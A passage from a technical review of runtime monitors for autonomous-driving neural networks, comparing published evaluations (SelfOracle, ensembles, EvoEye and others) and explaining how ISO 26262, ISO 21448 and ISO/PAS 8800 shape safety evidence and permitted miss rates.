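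Frosted blur is the most worrying case, because the two monitors together caught only 29% of the errors. The OOD monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and the amount of detail, and medium frosted blur evidently left these within their usual range in most images. If engineers had tested the pair only on noise and defocus, they would have measured no missed errors.

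## Does a better score on recorded data mean safer driving?

Most of the error rates given so far, including those for frosted blur, describe single images. A crash takes several seconds to develop, and whether it happens depends on what the network gets wrong, how long the error lasts and what the car does after an alarm. One monitor can therefore score better than another on recorded images and still prevent fewer crashes.

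### From a wrong output to a crash

Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10 of 100 frames. Its miss rate is 10% whether those misses are scattered or consecutive, but the effect on driving can differ. If they are scattered, tracking software can fill each gap from earlier frames, and the planner never loses the pedestrian. If they are consecutive, the pedestrian can disappear from the planner's data for up to a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

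The fallback matters just as much. In an invented test, a car without a monitor crashes in 20 of 100 simulated drives. Two monitors then watch the same drives, and the car brakes whenever they raise an alarm:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted (of 20) | 19 | 16 |
| Alarm too late to avoid the crash | 7 | 2 |
| False alarms (of 80 safe drives) | 30 | 5 |
| New crashes caused by braking | 3 | 0 |
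| Crashes that remain | 11 | 6 |

Monitor A has the better detection rate, 95% against 80%, but the car crashes almost twice as often with it.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

In a replay test, researchers feed recorded images to the network and its monitor, and the network's output doesn't affect which image comes next. In closed-loop simulation, the network's output controls a simulated car, and the simulator draws the next image from the car's new position.

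Suppose two networks each point a car one degree away from the lane's direction at 50 km/h. The first always errs to the right, and the second switches sides every tenth of a second. On recorded images, both are off by one degree on average. In a closed loop, the first car drifts about 24 centimetres a second, so if it starts 85 centimetres from the line, it crosses after three or four seconds. The second stays within a few centimetres of its course. Leaving the lane also produces views that a careful human driver never recorded, so the network may make further mistakes.

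If the car brakes after an alarm in a closed-loop test and doesn't crash, the alarm may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Researchers have to repeat the drive without the monitor to find out. Many avoid this by letting the network drive in the simulator and scoring the monitor's alarms without acting on them. The failures then result from actual driving errors, but the test doesn't cover the fallback, such as braking.

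### SelfOracle and the first warnings

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco et al., 2019; presented at a conference in 2020) tested a monitor called SelfOracle in this way. The driving networks turned a camera image into a steering angle. The best angle for a single image is usually unknown, so the researchers counted failures of the whole car, meaning collisions and departures from the road.

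SelfOracle reconstructs each camera image with an autoencoder. The average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction is the score, and an average over recent frames smooths it. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving. With F for the cumulative distribution and ε for the accepted false alarm rate, the threshold is

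θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

In one example, the fitted distribution has a mean of 0.038, and accepting false alarms on 1% of normal inputs puts the threshold at about 0.065. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of failure, but it controls the false alarm rate only in conditions like those in training.

The researchers ran 72 simulations at up to 30 mph (48 km/h) in the Udacity simulator, which is built on a game engine. The simulations combined three networks, three tracks and eight conditions, including rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if its window ended more than four seconds before the failure, which would leave time to react. The researchers compared SelfOracle with DeepRoad, which measures how far an image is from a sample of training images. DeepRoad's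 code was not public, so they wrote their own version.

| Monitor and accepted false alarm rate | Failures predicted (of 526) | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, 5% | 405 (77%) | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| SelfOracle, 1% | 294 (56%) | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad, 5% | 172 (33%) | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepRoad, 1% | 110 (21%) | 6.3% | 4.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a 77% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, but the results table gives a false alarm rate of 4.6%. If the windows follow each other without gaps, the higher rate means about one false alarm a minute on a sunny day. In changed conditions, only 28% of SelfOracle's alarms came before a failure.

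Performance barely fell when the researchers required warnings up to six seconds ahead. They suspect their set-up helped, because the simulated weather gradually worsened and improved over a minute. Heavy rain could have set off an alarm long before the car was in trouble.

### Dropout against ensembles

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether the driving network's own uncertainty gives better warnings in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used the same simulator with the DAVE-2 steering network, and measured how much the steering angle varied between repeated passes with dropout or between members of a deep ensemble. They took the highest value in each window as the score and again used a gamma distribution to set the threshold.

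They tested 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, and 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 networks. The baselines were SelfOracle and ThirdEye, which examines attention maps that show which parts of an image influenced the steering. Stocco and Tonella had worked on both, so they had little reason to understate the baselines' performance.

The three benchmarks contain 265 failures in total:

- extreme weather, with the day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these (21 one-lap simulations)
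- moderate rain, fog or snow without strong changes in light (30 simulations)
- "mutants", networks with deliberately introduced training faults, which drive in sunshine and sometimes leave the road

Each cell of the table gives precision and then recall, in per cent, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Mutants | Average F3 |
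|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22, 96 | 26, 83 | 63, 95 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42, 100 | 91, 89 | 100, 92 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42, 100 | 96, 92 | 100, 95 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100, 100 | 91, 90 | 98, 93 | 94 |
| SelfOracle | 72, 95 | 44, 84 | 65, 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 19, 94 | 12, 75 | 43, 95 | 66 |

The last column combines precision P and recall R in a way that gives recall much more weight:

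F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The ensemble of five had an F3 score of 87 in extreme weather, although more than half of its alarms were false. According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", which is true for some benchmarks and ensemble sizes but not for this one. SelfOracle scored 92 in extreme weather but predicted only 57% of the mutants' failures. It examines only the image, and a sunny road looks familiar even when the network is driving badly.

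Warning time changes the comparison. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph, a speed at which the car covers 40 metres in that time. These are the averages over all benchmarks, again as precision and recall:

| Time before failure | Dropout, 32 passes | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
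| 1 second | 39, 98 | 81, 100 | 100, 100 | 67, 94 | 25, 93 |
| 2 seconds | 38, 95 | 81, 97 | 100, 99 | 60, 79 | 25, 89 |
| 3 seconds | 34, 83 | 71, 84 | 89, 84 | 53, 64 | 24, 82 |

Dropout, ThirdEye and both ensembles each predicted between 82% and 84% of failures three seconds before they happened. The ensembles did better at that lead time almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms.

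On a desktop processor, the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds for 32 passes and 46.9 for 128, SelfOracle took 12.8, and ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles. The ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB of memory and dropout used 635 MB. SelfOracle used 27.6 GB, probably more because of the particular software than the method. Each copy of DAVE-2 is only 4.7 MB. With the larger networks that Sudhakar and colleagues ran on a computer sized for a car, an ensemble of ten added a quarter of a second per image.

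The reported figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Grewal and colleagues used the test results to select each method's best threshold. They also chose from many more configurations for the uncertainty methods, whereas they ran each baseline in the best configuration from its original paper. The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of whether the false alarms come from normal or changed conditions, and it doesn't report a false alarm rate per minute. Grewal and colleagues left testing a fallback for later.

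### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Lane keeping has few ways to fail. In traffic, a perception error may concern a car that will never cross the planned path. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose raising an alarm only if an error makes the car's current plan riskier. Their method assumes that another monitor has already noticed the error, for example because radar reports an object that the camera missed. It then works as follows:

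1. Software builds an alternative scene that corrects the suspected error, for example by adding the missing object.
2. A prediction network samples 1,000 possible futures for the perceived scene and 1,000 for the alternative, both with the car following its plan.
3. Each future gets a cost that rises with danger, based on time to collision or on distance and relative motion.
4. The cost that a share p of the perceived futures stay below becomes the threshold θ.
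5. The software estimates how likely the alternative scene is to exceed θ when the perceived scene does not, and raises an alarm if a cautious estimate is above 0.9.

With A for the cost in the perceived scene and B for the cost in the alternative, the quantity in the last step is

R(p) = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

The two costs are related, because most of the scene is the same, but the software can only sample them separately. Antonante and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound that holds however A and B are related:

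R(p) ≥ 1 − (s + m)/p, or 0 if this is negative

Here s is the share of alternative futures that stay below the threshold, and m is a margin for sampling error, which is 0.039 with 1,000 samples and 90% confidence. The method also raises the threshold slightly to allow for sampling error in the perceived scene. If p is 0.9 and a missed car in the planned path leaves 3% of the alternative futures below the threshold, the bound is 1 − (0.03 + 0.039)/0.9 = 0.92, and the alarm sounds. If the missed car is parked in a side street, the two sets of costs are similar and the alarm does not sound.

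The researchers tested this on 100 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a closed-loop simulator. They inserted perception errors such as ghost obstacles, missing vehicles and wrong speeds. Other vehicles reacted to the car, while pedestrians and cyclists kept to their recorded paths. The car crashed in 24 of the scenes. A perfect detector of perception errors would have raised an alarm in all 100, including the 76 where no alarm was needed to avoid a crash. The researchers designed the scenes by hand, so this ratio does not apply to ordinary traffic, but it shows that an error count can differ greatly from a crash count.

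Converted from the published shares into numbers of scenes, the results are:

| Monitor | Collisions predicted (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk from distance and motion, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 3.6 s |
| Relative risk from distance and motion, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 3.0 s |
| Relative risk from time to collision, p = 0.99 | 19 | 5 | 2.3 s |
| Collision probability above 0.99 | 22 | 57 | 3.5 s |
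| Worst-case reachability | 23 | 71 | 5.8 s |

The reachability method raises an alarm if two road users could collide by steering towards each other, which is possible in most traffic. The collision-probability method also raises an alarm for dangers unrelated to the perception error, such as a correctly detected car cutting in. Such an alarm is false as a warning about perception, though a driver might still welcome it.

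These results probably show the method at its best. The alternative scenes were the true positions and speeds with a little noise added, so the test assumed that the car had noticed its error and reconstructed the scene almost perfectly. The monitors described earlier often fail to notice errors. The mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover the best setting, p = 0.99, with 1,000 samples. The margin raises the required share to 1.029, but a share can't exceed 1, so the code must handle this case in some other way. The guarantee would need about 15,000 samples to cover this setting.

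The method took 0.29 seconds on average on a powerful desktop computer, with most of that time spent predicting the futures. Antonante and colleagues expect a faster prediction network to reduce the time, and they left closed-loop tests of the complete monitor for later.

### A learned monitor on a full driving stack

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo received raw data from simulated sensors, so the test included its perception errors. Many earlier tests had instead given the planner the true positions of all vehicles.

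EvoEye reads the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules produce. A small network combines the last five sets of messages, which cover a quarter of a second, and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. Cheng and colleagues compared it with three other monitors. The first, time to collision, divides the gap to another vehicle by the closing speed, so a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives three seconds. The second, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), is a set of explicit rules for matters such as minimum distance. The third is an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle, but it reads the same messages as EvoEye.

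The tests covered two types of scene. On a highway, six vehicles cut in, overtook or braked suddenly, with 20 adjustable settings. At an intersection without protected turns, five vehicles crossed or turned, with 10 settings. For each monitor, the researchers chose a threshold that gave false alarms on about 5% of safe frames in separate validation runs. In the tests, EvoEye raised an alarm on 48.9% of frames from the three seconds before a collision on the highway, and on 64.8% at the intersection. The best of the other monitors reached 11.1% and 35.0%.

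The advantage looks different when whole runs are counted. The next table uses the same thresholds and counts a run if any frame in it triggers an alarm. Its numbers are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Monitor | Highway crashes with an alarm (of 25) | Safe highway runs with an alarm (of 50) | Intersection crashes with an alarm (of 99) | Safe intersection runs with an alarm (of 33) |
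|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0 | Not stated | 99 | 33 |
| RSS | 3 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Autoencoder | 24 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| EvoEye | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |

EvoEye raised an alarm in every highway crash, but also in 42 of the 50 safe runs, which lasted only about 20 seconds each. A driver would soon stop trusting it. With a stricter threshold, which targeted 1% false alarms per frame, it raised an alarm in 21 highway crashes and 30 safe runs. At the intersection, the stricter threshold reduced the false alarms to 4, but EvoEye missed 35 of the 99 crashes.

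Cheng and colleagues point out that RSS was credited with detecting three highway crashes only because it raised alarms on frames too early to count as dangerous. The same problem affects EvoEye's warning times. Its median highway warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash, but the researchers labelled only the last three seconds as dangerous, so at least half of the first alarms came on frames that the frame-level test counts as safe. Some may have been responses to early signs of danger, and others may have been chance alarms in runs that happened to end in a crash. At the intersection, EvoEye's median warning came 2.8 seconds before the crash, compared with 1.1 seconds for warnings based on time to collision. For comparison, a car braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop.

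EvoEye can also search for new training scenes where its predictions are worst. Training on six more hours of simulation from these scenes raised the share of dangerous frames it caught from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the intersection. Six hours of random scenes lowered the highway figure to 42.6% and raised the intersection figure to 69.5%, so the choice of scenes mattered more than the amount of data.

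EvoEye had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from crashes in the same two types of scene used in the test, while the autoencoder learned only from frames without crashes and the other two used fixed rules. The results therefore don't show how EvoEye would handle a pedestrian stepping into the road, which was in neither scene.

### Monitors for end-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end network has no separate modules, so a monitor has fewer intermediate messages to read. Researchers often train a probe on the network's internal values instead. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) tested whether a monitor needs access to those values. For the planner VAD, a probe of internal values predicted large path errors with an AUROC of 0.868, while a monitor that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.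 For LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes, the probe reached 0.780 and a monitor of the outputs reached 0.825.

A developer who reported only the first number for each network could easily credit the internal values with information that was available without them. Advani therefore recommends measuring what the internal values add to a simpler monitor. The main test for VAD, however, counts a plan as a failure if its path is, on average, far from the recorded one, so a plan that passes a parked van safely on a different line can fail. Speed alone may also explain part of the high score, because a plan that runs half a second late is off by 14 metres at 100 km/h but only 3 metres at 20 km/h.

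*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests monitors on actual driving failures in simulation. Three networks (VAD, UniAD and DriveTransformer) drive the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The monitors must predict collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. One baseline, from *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, compares how the car's plan scores under different predictions of what other road users will do.

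Each event's score is the warning time in seconds, or zero if there was no alarm. Because the score combines missed events and late warnings, two monitors can have the same average even if one is safer. A monitor that warns two seconds before half of the collisions and misses the rest has the same average as one that warns one second before all of them. Which is safer depends on how quickly the car can respond.

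### Simulated images, chosen scenes and the missing fallback

A simulator's rain is made of drawn particles, and its camera has no dirt, glare or worn-out sensor unless someone adds them. An autoencoder trained on such clean images may easily detect a change of weather because nothing else in them changes. On a real road, shadows, dirt and new buildings also change the image, so false alarms could be more common. This objection is weaker for EvoEye, which uses positions and planned paths instead of pixels, though these still depend on how realistically the simulated sensors fail. Grewal and colleagues plan to test on physical vehicles.

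The choice of scenes has a larger visible effect. Time to collision missed every crash on the highway but raised an alarm before every crash at the intersection. SelfOracle beat the ensemble of five in extreme weather but did clearly worse on the mutants. Crashes were also common by design, ending a third of EvoEye's highway test runs and three quarters of its intersection runs. Crashes are so rare on real roads that most alarms from the same monitors would be false.

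Recordings have real images, but they aren't a better test than closed-loop simulation, because they contain few crashes and the car in them never reacts to the network. Engineers can use recordings to measure how often a monitor would interrupt normal driving, and simulation to test whether it warns early enough.

The fallback can be tested only if the alarm triggers it. In the simulated pedestrian scene of Guerin and colleagues, braking on every alarm prevented half of the crashes but eliminated most of the availability. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a newer test in which a monitor and a recovery system work around an existing driving network in closed-loop simulation. The test measures route success and driving quality. It gives competing recovery methods the same camera input and the same set of basic manoeuvres, so differences between them should come from how they choose a manoeuvre.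 The monitor is also tested separately on 80 pairs of routes, each with one familiar and one changed route.

A monitor's result would still apply only to the fallback used in the test. At 50 km/h, with 0.3 seconds for brake pressure to build, a hard stop at 8 m/s² takes about two seconds, so a three-second warning is enough. A gentler stop at 3 m/s² takes almost five seconds. Engineers who choose the gentler stop to protect the cars behind need an earlier warning, but the ensembles in Grewal and colleagues' test already predicted fewer failures three seconds ahead than one second ahead.

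## What evaluation frameworks and evidence does automotive safety engineering call for?

Before a carmaker releases a driving function, its engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole car is safe enough. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide that argument: ISO 26262 (2018) for faults, ISO 21448 (2022) for performance limits and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) for artificial intelligence. These are the editions that Abbaspour and colleagues cite in 2026.

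### Diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, engineers start by identifying hazards at the level of the whole car. They rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to the situation, and how easily someone can still control the car. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. A higher level requires more rigorous development. Engineers set requirements for a neural network itself only late in this process.

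In 2020, Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, compared uncertainty estimates with the diagnostics that engineers build into hardware. Both need three steps. Engineers list the ways in which the component can fail, design a check that detects each of them, and design a reaction. Diagnostic coverage describes how many of the faults the check detects. If a component fails at a rate λ and the check detects a share c of the failures, the undetected ones occur at the rate

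λ_undetected = λ · (1 − c)

For example, if a chip fails once in a million hours and its check has 99% coverage, an undetected failure occurs once in 100 million hours. The monitor in the opening example caught 40 of 50 wrong outputs, so its coverage was 80%. Coverage doesn't account for false alarms, so a monitor that rejected every output would reach 100%.

Aravantinos and Schlicht want faults defined more specifically than "missed object". Missing a pedestrian and missing a cyclist would be separate faults, as would mistaking a car for a pedestrian, and small and large errors in an object's heading could carry different integrity levels. Engineers would then measure the coverage for each fault. They wouldn't need a realistic uncertainty value, because a fault is either present or absent and the monitor reports it based only on whether the value crosses a threshold. Calibration is therefore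 less important for fault detection than many papers on uncertainty suggest.

The comparison with hardware has limits. ISO 26262 lists typical hardware faults and diagnostics, but Aravantinos and Schlicht did not expect a similar list for neural networks soon, because companies still used them for such different functions. Hardware failures are also random, so engineers can run a part for a long time and count how often it fails. Software fails the same way every time it receives the same input in the same internal state. Engineers are supposed to fix such a failure when they find it, and the standard prescribes development processes for software instead of a failure rate.

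Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that a neural network, though it is software, resembles hardware in that nobody can predict when it will fail. For example, its output may change if a pedestrian moves slightly in the image. That is a good reason to measure a network's failures statistically, but the result depends on the mix of conditions. A monitor that catches 95% of errors in fog and 20% of errors with half-hidden pedestrians has 57.5% coverage if the two kinds of error are equally common, but 27.5% if nine in ten errors involve half-hidden pedestrians.

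Many other methods in ISO 26262 fit neural networks poorly. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, counts 75 risk-reduction techniques in the part on software. For ASIL D, about two thirds either do not apply to machine learning or would need changes. One of these is fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a value. Corrupting one weight among millions reveals little about a network's robustness, so Henriksson suggests leaving dropout on during tests instead.

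### Acceptance criteria and validation targets in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 can require evidence for a component that ISO 26262 leaves at QM. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving function for motorways. A car on a similar road beside the motorway wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers the function to the driver, who accepts. They rate the possible injuries as severe and the situation as moderately hard to control but rare, which gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. A monitor that checks the operational design domain (ODD) can therefore matter for safety even without an ASIL.

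An acceptance criterion defines how much risk may remain. One common principle is that the new function must be at least as good as what it replaces. Another is a positive risk balance, meaning the safety benefits outweigh any new risks. Engineers then derive validation targets, measurable goals for each class of driving scenario. They test whether the function meets these targets in simulation, on a track or on the road, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

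Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example criterion. Their example ODD monitor must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. These two requirements conflict if each score counts as a classification, because the monitor computes at least 180,000 scores in ten hours and 99% accuracy would allow at least 1,800 of them to be wrong.

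Even the stricter figure, one false classification in ten hours, is one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h, which is a thousand times the permitted rate of undesired events. The monitor would meet the criterion only if at most one false classification in a thousand led to such an event. The paper gives no evidence for that ratio, which a carmaker would have to establish.

This is easier when a driver supervises the car. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe a lane-keeping system whose steering force has a fixed limit. The limit prevents violent swerves and the driver can correct a gentle drift, so engineers might accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours and test for that rate directly on the road. In a Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away until it asks for help, engineers can't rely on the driver to correct a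 drift.

### Evidence for AI components under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the other two standards when an AI model contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system and link each one to data requirements. They then search for AI errors that could violate a requirement, analyse the causes and choose measures to prevent or mitigate the errors. In the ODD example, one onboard measure is to rely more on the remaining sensors when one fails, and one measure outside the car is to update the map at least every 24 hours.

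The evidence comes from testing both the AI system alone and the larger system that contains it against the safety requirements. Engineers also have to monitor the AI system after release. If they modify it, they need a new approval before it returns to use.

The summary includes no minimum detection rate for a monitor. Werling and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the acceptance criterion for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. They consider ISO 21448 vague on how to do this for Level 3 and above. They think ISO 26262 doesn't help either, because it expects engineers to resolve every error they find. But no current perception system can locate every pedestrian within 50 metres to the nearest metre, however long engineers work on it.

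Werling and colleagues present their own framework as the remedy, so they have an interest in this criticism. But Henriksson made a similar point in 2023, before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, writing that ISO 21448 and the planned specification did not elaborate on how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning.

ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) explains that ISO must turn a publicly available specification (PAS) into a full standard within six years or withdraw it. For the 2024 edition, that period ends in 2030. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS, in 2019.

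### From an injury rate to a permitted miss rate

BMW used the framework by Werling and colleagues to develop its first Level 3 system and obtain regulatory approval for it. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework sets the acceptance criterion by comparison with human drivers:

k · λ_system < λ_human

Here λ is the number of injuries per hour at a given level of severity, and k is a safety factor above 1. In an example with made-up figures, people suffer 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving, which gives a λ_human of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for severe injuries or worse. For a sudden event, such as a pedestrian stepping into the lane, the injury rate of the automated system is

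λ_injury = λ_s · p_b · p_c · p_i

where λ_s is how often the event occurs per hour, p_b is the chance that the car reacts wrongly, p_c is the chance that this leads to a collision, and p_i is the chance that the collision causes the injury. Engineers can estimate λ_s from fleet data, p_c from calculations or simulation, and p_i from accident statistics and crash simulations. They then solve the equation for p_b.

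The same calculation can set a target for a monitor. Suppose engineers choose a safety factor of 3 and allot 2% of the resulting limit to pedestrians in the lane, which leaves 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour. A pedestrian appears once in 10,000 hours, a wrong reaction leads to a collision half of the time, and one collision in five causes a severe injury. The permitted chance of a wrong reaction is then

p_b ≤ 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁴ × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁴

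Assuming the fallback always works in time, the monitor may miss at most 1% of the detector's errors if the detector misses 1% of these pedestrians, and at most 0.5% if the detector misses 2%.

Werling and colleagues also show how redundancy can reduce the amount of test data needed. In their example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them find one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. They estimate the chance of a miss as (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k misses in n encounters, which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

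The hundredfold reduction depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If a common cause made two sensors fail together in one of 1,000 encounters, the car would miss pedestrians about 90 times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters could easily include no such failure. Werling and colleagues call the assumption a first analysis and justify it by noting that the sensors work in different ways. That justification is weaker for a monitor that uses the same camera image as the network it checks.

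### The Chalmers framework for supervisors

A target such as "miss at most 1% of errors" still requires an agreed test. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, propose one for monitors, which they call supervisors. The group included researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars. Each supervisor must produce one anomaly score per image. All supervisors in a test watch the same network and have access to the same internal values, and their developers may not use the unfamiliar images. The framework has six test cases:

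| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Test images (familiar, unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters from many alphabets | 10,000, 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 10,000, 10,000 |
| Simulated sunny motorway | The same motorway in fog | 788, 787 |
| Simulated sunny motorway | Simulated city streets | 788, 488 |
| Real drives by day without rain | Real drives at night | 127,500, 75,000 |
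| Real drives by day without rain | Real drives in rain | 127,500, 60,000 |

Five of the seven metrics are AUROC, AUPR and values at fixed thresholds. The other two measure coverage, the share of images that the supervisor accepts. The first is the coverage at which the network's accuracy returns to its level on familiar images alone, and the second is the coverage that remains once the supervisor has rejected every unfamiliar image.

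The researchers tried the framework on two supervisors. A softmax threshold on the CIFAR-10 case had an AUROC of 0.857, but the coverage metrics showed that it had little practical use. To restore the network's original accuracy of 91.9%, the supervisor had to reject 77% of the images, although only half were unfamiliar. No threshold removed all the unfamiliar images without also removing all the familiar ones. Part of this failure comes from the test, because the familiar and unfamiliar images include some of the same types of animals and vehicles.

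The other supervisor, a variational autoencoder, perfectly separated the sunny motorway from both fog and city streets. These cases are too easy for ranking good supervisors, since the researchers added artificial fog to the ordinary test images. The autoencoder also ran without a perception network, so the experiment could not show whether it caught any errors. The paper reports no results for the real drives at night and in rain, which are closest to what a carmaker needs.

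### How training quality affects detection

Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tested how a monitor's performance changes as its network learns. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and saved each one every ten passes through the data, along with the version that had the highest training accuracy. They attached three monitors to each of the 84 saved networks: the largest softmax score, ODIN, and OpenMax, which estimates the probability of an unknown class. The table shows AUROC for the version of each network with the best test accuracy.

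| Network | House numbers: ODIN, OpenMax, softmax | Random noise: ODIN, OpenMax, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 97.2%, 93.2%, 95.3% | 95.5%, 95.2%, 99.0% |
| VGG16 | 88.2%, 85.4%, 89.3% | 5.5%, 6.0%, 33.0% |
| WRN-28 | 83.5%, 84.4%, 88.8% | 99.8%, 95.6%, 97.7% |
| WRN-40 | 89.4%, 86.5%, 89.5% | 83.5%, 87.5%, 83.8% |

Monitors generally worked better on more accurate networks. On Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. The trend was weaker for house numbers, and random noise showed no clear pattern. The later, more accurate versions of VGG16 usually assigned higher confidence to noise than to photographs, so all three monitors did much worse than guessing. Some earlier versions that were 85–92% accurate did not have this problem. The researchers attribute the change to overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training images.

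Small differences between networks matter more for a safety case. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. The softmax score varied too, although it has no settings that could have become outdated. The training results didn't indicate which version would work best with a monitor. All the images were small photographs, so the size of the effect on road scenes is unknown. But an engineer who retrains a network can't assume that the monitor's old results still apply, even if the new network is equally accurate.

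Henriksson and colleagues also found a flaw in one of their coverage metrics. It requires each network to return to its own original accuracy, so a better network faces a stricter test. They therefore added a metric that measures coverage at a fixed error rate of 10%. This is closer to a safety requirement, because the permitted error rate is the same for every network.

### The benchmark of safety monitors

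Ferreira and colleagues based their 2021 benchmark on fault injection. They added new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changed conditions and adversarial attacks to test images, then recorded how the network and its monitor responded. They judged each alarm by whether the image was out-of-distribution and whether the alarm stopped a wrong output. They also measured time and memory.

The 79 test sets came from traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and the three monitors were Outside-the-Box, ODIN and one that reconstructs the input image. The main metric was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP for caught errors, TN for useful outputs, FP for false alarms and FN for missed errors, it is

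MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

It is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0 for a random one. The monitor in the opening example gets 0.54, and one that accepts every output gets 0 by convention.

The results varied widely. The reconstruction monitor reached 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 for the same signs in heavy fog. No monitor was significantly better than the others over all the test sets. On familiar images, all three made the system worse. For example, the network alone had an MCC of 0.96 on traffic signs, and adding a monitor lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.64.

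The conclusion that the monitors are no better than random applies only to the thresholds used in this test. For ODIN, the researchers set the threshold at the lowest confidence they found on the training images, which should cause few false alarms on familiar images. Yet ODIN rejected 99% of familiar traffic signs in one test, so the threshold evidently didn't work as intended, and a better one might have given a different result. The failure still counts against the monitor, because a car needs a working threshold, but it is only weak evidence that ODIN's scores contain no useful information.

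Monitoring took about 96% of the processing time for all three methods. On a laptop-class processor, ODIN took 25 milliseconds per image and the reconstruction monitor took 222. The perception network was very small, so monitoring would probably take a smaller share of the time with a modern one.

### Seven sources of perceptual uncertainty

The test frameworks take the labels and test images as given, but Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, ask where these come from. They propose that safety requirements should limit how uncertain a perception system may be about each fact it needs, such as a pedestrian's position, and they list seven factors that affect this uncertainty. The examples in the table are invented.

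| Factor | Example | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | Is a person on a skateboard a pedestrian? | Expert review, disagreement between labellers |
| Scenarios used in development | Few people in dark clothing | Statistics on the data, field tests |
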